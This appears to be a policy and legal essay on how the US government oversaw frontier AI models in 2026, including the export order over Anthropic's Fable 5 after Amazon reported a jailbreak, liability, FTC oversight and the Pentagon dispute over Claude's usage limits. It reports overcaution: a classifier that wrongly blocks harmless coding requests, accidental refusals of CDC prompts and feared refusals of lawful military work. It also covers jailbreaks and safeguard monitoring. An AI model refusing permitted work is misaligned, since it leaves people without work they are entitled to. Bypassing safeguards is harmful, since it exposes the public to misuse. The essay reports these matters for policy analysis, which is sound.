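A regulator can block a safe model or let a dangerous one through. To compare the costs, suppose that developers submit 100 models over several years, and that:

- releasing a dangerous model causes $5 billion of harm
- each month of delay loses $100 million in benefits per model, $80 million of it from break-ins that defenders would have prevented with the model
- the review takes a month, catches 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones
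- a flagged model waits three more months, after which the developer has made it safe.

These numbers are invented. In the last column of the table, vetted defenders can use a model while its release is delayed. They recover $60 million of the $80 million, so a month's delay costs only $40 million.

| Losses, in billions of dollars | 10 dangerous models | 2 dangerous models | 2 dangerous models, early access for defenders |
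|---|---|---|---|
| **No review** | **50.0** | **10.0** | **10.0** |
| Harm from dangerous models that pass the review | 10.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Benefits lost while every model waits a month | 10.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| Benefits lost while flagged models wait longer | 5.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| **Total with review** | **25.1** | **15.4** | **7.4** |

If 10 of the models are dangerous, the review halves the losses. If only two are, it does more harm than good, mostly because it delays every model by a month and much less because of wrongful blocks. The review breaks even between three and four dangerous models. Giving defenders early access makes it worthwhile even with two, which is a strong reason to combine any compulsory review with trusted access.

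The result also depends heavily on how much harm a dangerous model would cause. If a small chance of a catastrophe raised the average harm to $20 billion, the review would pay for itself with fewer than one dangerous model in 100. If attackers could easily get a similar model elsewhere, the review would prevent much less harm. Officials may also worry more about approving a dangerous model than about delaying a safe one, because the public will blame them for the first, but nobody can identify the hospital that a delayed model would have protected.

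An emergency power would let developers release safe models without the month's wait, but some harm would happen before the government issued an order. That may be tolerable for a wave of computer break-ins, which officials could interrupt, but not for a biological weapon, because a single successful attack could be catastrophic. Delay also hurts defenders most in cybersecurity, while few people need a model's help with dangerous pathogens. Compulsory review is therefore easier to justify for biological weapons than for cyberattacks, where it may be enough to give defenders early access and let the government intervene later. The review under Executive Order 14409 instead covers only cyber capabilities.

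## Export controls, liability and other existing law

Congress has passed none of these bills, but officials and victims can already use other laws against developers. The Commerce Department can restrict exports, victims of misuse can sue, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misleads the public. Legislators wrote most of these laws before frontier models existed, so it is often unclear how they apply.

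### When access counts as an export

The Export Administration Regulations cover some transfers inside the United States as well as exports that leave the country. If a company in San Francisco gives controlled technology or source code to a Canadian engineer working there on a temporary visa, the regulations treat this as an export to Canada, known as a "deemed export". The rule does not apply when the recipient is a US citizen or lawful permanent resident.

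The Commerce Department usually controls an item by publishing a rule for all exporters. But its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a single company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a license for a particular kind of export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that normally precedes a rule (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The department had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, but before June 2026 it had never used one to control access to an AI model.

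Using a model over the internet probably does not count as an export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and a chatbot's users never see the model's weights or source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. BIS also issued three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside the rules, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the Commerce Department already had that power.

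The department has two possible replies. The first is that access gradually transfers the technology, because a foreign company could ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. But the regulations don't treat giving someone a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

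The better reply is that some of the model's answers might count as technology, which the regulations define to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. An answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool might qualify. Rozenshtein finds the department's authority at least plausible, partly for this reason. This theory applies well to misuse, but it supports controls on dangerous answers much better than it supports a ban on foreigners using the model for any purpose.

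Model weights are the clearest candidate for export controls because they are the technology itself. But controlling a closed model's weights would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to repair the model's safeguards.

### The order over Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to a few Project Glasswing partners with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and several private organizations had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the preceding weeks, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

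On Thursday, June 11, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around some of the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon had already notified Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

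Officials spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Some later accounts attribute this deadline to the written directive, but Anthropic says the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. and mentions no 90-minute limit in its statement.

In a letter quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide", or to any foreign person anywhere. He wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

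The directive left Americans free to use both models. But Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

Business customers also had to check their own systems. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that a sales platform or programming tool might send requests to a restricted model without its users knowing. A company could therefore have given a foreign employee access by accident. According to an article on Mondaq, Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. An order about a model's hacking ability may therefore reduce ordinary users' privacy.

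### The disagreement over the danger

Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. It objected that officials had given no details of their concern in the letter, and that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic argued that applying that standard to every developer would essentially stop all new frontier releases. It still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

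A senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, said Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model.

Anthropic's later tests support its side. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. In one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. If that is right, this jailbreak gave attackers no help they couldn't already get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the government has not published its own evidence.

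BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that CAISI handled such assessments. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That account makes the emergency order hard to explain unless officials had concerns other than the safeguards.

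Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations for Mythos access, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The company widely named in the press denied any such ties. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company's access when the government asked.

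### How access returned

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington over the weekend, but by Tuesday, June 16, the talks had reached an impasse. Two days later, four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, and who would decide when to restore access. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the statute on emerging technologies. Kessler later said that an "is informed" letter did not require an interagency review.

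On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion argued that the department had exceeded its legal authority. Lutnick had relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence in particular countries. Mayer Brown thinks there was some factual basis for that concern, but no precedent for using the regulation to restrict every foreign person worldwide.

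Lutnick eased the order on June 26. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, and that its foreign employees could use the model again. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, and Fable remained under export controls.

He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored public access to Fable on July 1. Legion then dropped its case, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* notes, so no court decided whether the order was lawful.

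Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm that represented Legion, lists three commitments from Lutnick's final letter. Anthropic would detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own account is more specific. It promised to:

- give designated agencies earlier access to the most capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help test them
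- tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- dedicate staff and computing power to joint research
- work toward a voluntary testing standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often too, and Anthropic sends blocked requests to an older model. Some programmers with harmless requests therefore get the older model because of a safeguard against a technique that, by Anthropic's account, offered attackers nothing new.

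A proposal to score jailbreaks, which Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, may prove more useful. A jailbreak would score higher if it gives users more than existing tools do, works for many kinds of attack, takes little effort to turn into an attack, and is easy to find. Amazon's discovery would presumably have scored low on the first criterion. With a shared scale, the two sides could at least have argued about something more specific than whether Anthropic was taking the matter seriously.

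Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The law firm Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

### The restricted launch of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI got similar treatment without an export order. In mid-June, an administration official told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level, but that any model that did would have to go through the administration. On June 26, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 Sol only to a small group of partners.

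*US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) reports that the administration approved these partners. OpenAI used softer wording in the statement reproduced by Mayer Brown, saying that it had shared their participation with the government. OpenAI described the arrangement as a short-term step and the best route to wider access. But *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) also quotes the company as saying that it did not want "this kind of government access process" to become the long-term default.

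The model became publicly available on July 9, 13 days after the announcement. The process was more orderly than what happened to Fable, because nobody lost a product they already relied on. It was also harder to challenge in court, because a company that agrees to a request has no order to contest.

### Liability for someone else's crime

A victim of misuse could also sue the developer for negligence. In most American states, the victim has to show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm.

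Suppose a gang uses a closed model to break into a hospital's network and lock its records. The attack costs the hospital $40 million, and it sues the model's developer. The developer's monitoring system had flagged the gang's account three weeks before the attack. The developer had promised in its framework that a person would review such alerts within a day, but nobody reviewed this one.

The developer would probably first argue that it owed the hospital no duty, because the hospital was never its customer. People generally have no duty to protect strangers from criminals, but courts make exceptions, particularly when the defendant's own conduct created or increased the danger. Courts also consider whether the harm was foreseeable, and the developer would struggle to argue that ransomware was unforeseeable if its own system card had warned about it. A developer that tests for dangerous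 abilities and publishes the results therefore also creates evidence against itself.

The failure to take care looks easier to prove. Reviewing the alert would have taken a few minutes, and the developer had promised to do it. In other cases a court might compare a developer's safeguards with those of other developers. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary schemes with many participants tend to become standards of care. A developer that refused voluntary government testing might then have to explain its refusal to a jury, even though no law required the testing.

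Causation may be the hospital's hardest problem, because the gang could have turned to another model if the developer had closed the account. Suppose the evidence shows that gangs like this one succeed in 3 percent of attempts with the best alternative and in 5 percent with the developer's model. Three of every five successful attacks would then have happened anyway, so the chance that the developer's failure made the difference is 40 percent, and a civil court normally requires more than 50 percent.

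In general, this chance equals (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, where p₁ and p₀ are the success rates with and without the model. A victim who relies on statistics alone therefore has to show that the model at least doubled the attackers' success rate. Hong and colleagues' central estimate was that novices in the laboratory succeeded 1.42 times as often with a model, which would put the chance at only about 30 percent. Logs could be more useful to the hospital, because the general success rates matter much less if the logs record the model finding a flaw that other available models consistently miss.

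The developer would also argue that the gang's crime was an intervening cause, a later act that breaks the link between the developer's carelessness and the harm. This defense often works when the crime was a surprise. It is weaker when the conduct was careless because it created the risk of that crime, as when a landlord leaves a broken lock on an apartment building and a burglar walks in. The developer had a monitoring system because criminals might use its model.

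A hospital that wins may still recover only part of its losses. Many states limit negligence claims for purely financial harm, so the hospital would emphasize damaged computers and injured patients. A jury might also assign 60 percent of the blame to the gang, 25 percent to the hospital for failing to install an update, and 15 percent to the developer. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the developer would owe $6 million of $40 million in damages. In some other states, it could also owe part or all of the gang's share, because the gang is unlikely to appear in court.

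Lawsuits probably work best against a developer or deployer that ignored a clear warning about a particular customer. They work much less well against one that released a dangerous model with safeguards slightly worse than its rivals', because the victim may never learn which model the attackers used.

### Catastrophes, insurance and safe harbors

Liability also gives a developer too little reason to prevent harm that it could never pay for. Suppose a developer has $2 billion in assets and its model creates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $500 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is $500 million a year. But the developer can lose no more than its $2 billion, so its expected loss is only $2 million a year. A safeguard that cost $20 million a year and halved the risk would reduce society's expected loss by $250 million a year, but it would reduce the developer's by only $1 million, so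 the developer would not pay for it.

The largest developers have far more to lose. Anthropic's last funding round before the export order valued it at $965 billion, according to Herrera and Nolan. But much of that value would disappear if a court held the company responsible for a catastrophe, and no company could compensate people who had died.

Compulsory insurance could correct part of this. If the small developer had to carry $50 billion of coverage, an insurer would need to charge at least $50 million a year. The safeguard would cut that to $25 million, so the developer would gain by paying $20 million for it. This works only if the insurer can tell a good safeguard from a bad one. Insurers price car insurance using millions of past claims, but nobody has comparable records for catastrophes involving AI models. An insurer might therefore exclude the worst cases, which matter most here.

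The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear plant operators to buy insurance and share further losses across the industry, up to a limit on their total liability. A comparable requirement for AI developers would need a new law. For now, customers can demand insurance or compensation in their contracts with developers, but those terms do little for other people who are harmed.

A safe harbor instead protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. Ropes & Gray notes that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may protect companies from liability, including antitrust claims, when they share certain information about threats. This protection is sensible because a developer that fears a lawsuit might not disclose an attack. California's SB 813 does not create a safe harbor, because it treats an approved audit only as evidence.

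A broader safe harbor for developers that follow a framework or pass an audit would be riskier. It would give developers a clear standard to meet and might lead more of them to test their models. But once a developer had met the conditions, it would have little legal reason to do more, and people harmed by its models might get no compensation. Experts still disagree about which tests are good enough, so a legislature would be basing legal protection on a checklist that could soon be out of date.

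### Broken promises and the FTC

The FTC can act against a company for deceptive business practices without proving who caused an attack or that a criminal ever misused the product. It generally has to show that the company made a claim that was likely to mislead reasonable customers and that mattered to their decisions.

The FTC could bring a case against a developer that told business customers it screens every request for signs of hacking but switched off the screening classifier in one product to save money, even if no harm resulted. It would find a promise to "take safety seriously" much harder to challenge, because the phrase is too vague to test. A promise about the future is also harder to challenge if the company meant it at the time and announced its change of mind, as Anthropic did in February when it withdrew its promise to pause.

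For a first violation of this general ban, the FTC usually obtains an order telling the company to stop, and can seek fines if the company breaks it. State attorneys general enforce similar laws. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and attorneys general. A company could respond by promising less, as with the state disclosure laws.

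On September 30, 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation concerned AI safety and had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The confirmation shows that developers' safety practices can attract a federal investigation without any new AI statute. It does not mean that any company broke the law or that the FTC will bring a deception case.

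### Prosecuting the attackers

Hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud are crimes whether or not the criminal uses AI. Executive Order 14409 directs the attorney general to prioritize cases in which people use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers, but it creates no new offense. Prosecution has the advantage of punishing the person who meant to do harm, and it need not restrict anyone else's access to a model. A developer's logs may help investigators identify the culprit.

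Many attackers live in countries that will not extradite them, and some work for those countries' governments, so the threat of prison does little to deter them. Arrests after a successful biological attack would come too late. Prosecutors also put little pressure on developers, except perhaps those that knowingly help a criminal.

### Speed, predictability, appeal and secrecy

| Tool | Speed | Predictability | Appeal | Transparency |
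|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | Hours | Poor, with no published criteria for models | No hearing beforehand; limited review in court | A private letter |
| Negligence suit | Usually years | Poor until courts have decided more cases | Full trial and appeal | Mostly public, unless the parties settle |
| FTC deception case | Months or years | Fairly good for specific promises | The company can contest the case and appeal | Investigation mostly private; complaint and order public |
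| Prosecution of attackers | Months or years, if police can reach them | Good, since the crimes are well defined | Full trial and appeal | Mostly public |

Only the export-control letter is fast enough for an emergency, but it gives the developer the least protection. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law normally used to challenge federal agencies, so a company has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. By the time a judge rules on that, the company may have settled with the government to get its product back.

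The department could make export controls more predictable. Mayer Brown suggests that once officials identify the technical features that worry them, they could publish a control that applies to every developer, under an existing category for newly controlled items. A published control would take longer to write than a letter, but developers could check their models against it before release.

### How voluntary the review is

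Officials still describe the review of new models under Executive Order 14409 as voluntary. But when Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

Suppose that taking part would delay a developer's launch at a cost of $100 million, and that an export order would cost it $500 million. If the chance of an order is 30 percent for a developer that stays out and 5 percent for one that takes part, taking part reduces the expected loss from an order by $125 million, which is more than the delay costs. The developer can still legally stay out, but the government has made that choice much more expensive.

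This pressure works only if cooperation offers enough protection. If taking part reduced the chance of an order only to 20 percent, doing so would save $50 million, and the developer would do better to stay out. Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards, and a source close to the company told Axios that it had notified officials of the release date several times and heard no objection. Anthropic still received an export order three days after the launch. Other developers could reasonably conclude that they should cooperate more closely, or that cooperation doesn't help much.

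Kessler defended the restrictions as a step toward objective standards for the whole government (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). A government that discovers a real danger does need some way to act the same day, but the emergency orders proposed in the FRONTIER Act would also allow that, with more protection for the developer.

The review is voluntary only in that no law requires it. For a developer whose next model is at least as capable as Mythos, it is closer to an unwritten license requirement, and the company doesn't know what it has to do to qualify. An openly mandatory review could restrict such a company less if it had published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal.

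## Conflicts of interest in industry and government

An unwritten requirement also makes it easier for the people who shape it to pursue other aims. Large developers may want rules that hold back their competitors. A government that asks for safeguards against misuse also wants hacking tools and military AI for itself. These interests don't make engagement a mistake, but either can divert it from protecting the public.

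### How companies can capture a regulator

Regulatory capture happens when officials who should oversee an industry for the public's benefit end up serving the industry instead. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that companies often seek regulation themselves, because rules can keep competitors out. Officials can be captured without being bribed, because they may hear from companies far more often than from anyone else and come to share their view of the problem.

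In AI, conflicts of interest probably arise mainly through expertise. UK AISI relies on developers for access to unreleased models, and METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack depended on free credits from OpenAI. A tester in that position may hesitate to offend a company even if the company asks for nothing in return. People also move between government and industry. Taylor, who set up CAISI, now runs an AI company. Such moves spread scarce knowledge, but an official who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to be lenient with it.

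The government sometimes puts industry leaders in charge of the panels that advise it. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a panel on future military technology. Its leaders include Elon Musk, whose company competes with other frontier developers, and Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril. Three watchdog groups sued, claiming the Pentagon had violated the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires many advisory panels to have balanced membership and public meetings. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that in November a judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve the panel's records. She has not yet decided whether the Pentagon broke the law.

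Large companies can also gain from rules that cover their smaller competitors. A compulsory audit costing $10 million a year, for example, would take 0.05 percent of revenue from a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, and 20 percent from one with $50 million. The larger company might welcome the audit even if it didn't improve safety. The state disclosure laws reduce this risk by placing most duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

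In 2024 Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and two colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence American rules. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies steer officials toward some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, ten mentioned funding academics, and nine mentioned controlling information. The experts worried mostly that regulatory capture would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that favored some goals over others. These are informed opinions rather than measurements, but they count against the idea that captured regulators always regulate too much.

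### Who shaped the 2026 framework

In August, officials presented the unpublished review framework to only a handful of companies, which agreed to it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, objected that the public could not see who was shaping the framework or judge the quality of the government's tests.

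The secrecy also hides what the companies asked for. In June, OpenAI publicly proposed a review that could not block a release. The voluntary framework looks closer to that proposal than to Anthropic's call for a power to block unsafe models. But the president's order had already ruled out using the process to require a license, so the resemblance is weak evidence that OpenAI influenced the framework.

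According to Nolan, smaller and open-source developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Some companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model. Others think that leaving open models out will help companies catch up with the leaders, because they will face fewer obstacles. Both effects are possible, but nobody has yet shown that customers are switching. Smaller and open-source developers have a stronger complaint about secrecy, because their largest competitors have seen the terms.

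Critics with very different politics agree on this point. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, said the framework is a rulebook that cannot work if only technology companies know what it contains. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favors lighter regulation, called it a "de facto licensing regime".

Political spending is a visible form of industry influence. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The spending shows how much the industry cares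 about regulation, but also that its members disagree about it. A legislator who took money from either side might have voted the same way without it.

### When a company asks to be regulated

Developers can fairly reply that they may be asking for rules because the danger is real. They can examine their models before anyone else, and UK AISI has independently confirmed much of what they said about hacking. A company that expects to be careful also has an honest reason to want its rivals bound by the same rules.

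A company's conduct can help show whether it supports regulation out of concern about risk or out of self-interest. A company that is sincerely concerned should make the same requests in private meetings as in public, support rules that burden it more than its rivals, and keep supporting them after it loses its lead. It should also accept an exemption for small developers whose models pose little risk. A company mainly interested in keeping out competitors would resist that exemption and prefer requirements it already meets.

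Anthropic's conduct in June is mildly reassuring. Even after the Fable 5 order, it still supported a government power to block unsafe models, though it wanted a fairer process. But a predictable process would also suit a large company with many lawyers. The drafts and comments that companies sent officials before August would be better evidence, and publishing them need not reveal any test questions.

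A company's motive for proposing a rule matters a great deal when officials have to take its word for where a threshold should be set. It matters less when outsiders can judge the rule themselves. For example, a requirement to report stolen model weights within a few days would be sensible whichever company proposed it.

### The limits on military use of Claude

Governments have their own interests, which can conflict with a developer's safeguards, as in the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The basic facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

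The department began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, in March 2025. Anthropic's terms for the department were already looser than those for ordinary customers. They permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the department typed into the model and had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits.

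That fall, the department insisted on the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it argued that AI enables things that existing law was not written to address.

Suppose an agency lawfully buys location records, shopping histories and public posts from data brokers. Reading them all would once have taken thousands of analysts, so the agency could look closely at only a few people. A model might read everything and write a profile of each person in a city. Courts would have to decide whether every step was lawful, but if it was, "all lawful uses" would permit the whole exercise.

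On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then announced that nobody who did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

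Agencies obeyed quickly. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier, issued the company stop-work orders.

In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate statutes. The label had usually been applied to companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic received the notice on March 4. The same day, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about new contract language and said the two sides were "very close".

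### The department's case

The department's best argument is that elected officials should decide how the country fights, because they answer to voters for it and a company's executives don't. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of a system that operations depend on.

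The boundaries could matter in an emergency. Suppose an officer wants a model to match 50 targets to weapons, with one person approving the whole list in two minutes. Anthropic might consider that autonomous warfare, while the department might consider it human control. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond these usage limits, but a commander could reasonably dislike even an optional call.

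Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A developer trains its limits into a model that nobody fully understands, so the department feared that a future version might refuse an order at a critical moment. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, apparently by accident, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

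Lin replied that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has it, and that the department tests each new model before use. This removes the concern about a remote shutdown, but not entirely the concern about hidden refusals, because the department's testers could miss rare behavior as easily as any other testers could.

WFMD reports that department spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the limits would have restricted the department little in practice. But this also slightly weakens Anthropic's position, since the company refused a large customer over uses the customer said it didn't want. The two sides mainly disagreed about whether the department's assurances were enough.

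### The company's case

Anthropic accepted that the military makes military decisions. Amodei said its exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Hegseth had said he had many suppliers to choose from.

The company's strongest point is that the department's behavior didn't match its stated fear. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the same product he then called a danger. In April, news reports said the NSA had begun deploying Mythos. The Pentagon itself used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). An agency can depend on a supplier it distrusts, but an agency that expected sabotage would hardly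 behave like this.

Anthropic objected to a punishment that extended to its other customers, but never claimed a right to the department's business. Lawfare, a site about law and national security, took a similar view early on. It saw real concerns about Claude's reliability as a military product, but thought the designation went beyond what the law allowed.

### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, which reached opposite results.

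| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the department, 2 to 1 |
| Meaning of the risk | An "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system | A supplier might manipulate a system, even with good intentions |
| Free speech | The department punished Anthropic for its criticism | No unlawful retaliation |
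| Process | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Any shortfall was harmless |

Differences in the statutes' wording explain part of the split. The majority in Washington found that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

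Under the majority's broad reading, the department could designate any developer after a contract dispute, because every developer trains its models to refuse some things. Anthropic made a similar complaint on October 13, when it asked for a rehearing. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* quotes the company's claim that the court had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor".

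On November 18, the government urged the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear Anthropic's suit (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018. Unless the court rehears the case, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and can stop contractors from using it in their department work. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

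Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business. It could evidently survive that, since it went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A smaller developer threatened with the same designation would probably have signed, and the public might never have heard about it.

The government has also proposed contract terms that would give it the same freedom with every AI tool it buys, according to Mondaq. If most developers accept, their own rules will do little to stop an agency from misusing a model. Their monitoring wouldn't help either. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the system can't block anything. This secrecy is reasonable for classified work, but it leaves no one outside the government to monitor how agencies use the model.

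### The NSA as evaluator and user

The NSA decides which models count as covered frontier models and leads the classified testing of their hacking abilities. It also breaks into foreign networks to gather intelligence, so it has a use for the abilities it tests.

Suppose a model under review finds 40 unknown flaws in a popular network router. The NSA could report them all to the manufacturer so that hospitals can install a fix, or it could keep three secret to spy on a foreign ministry, which would leave every hospital with that router exposed to anyone else who finds them. Keeping a flaw secret is also riskier than it used to be, because others will soon have models that can find it.

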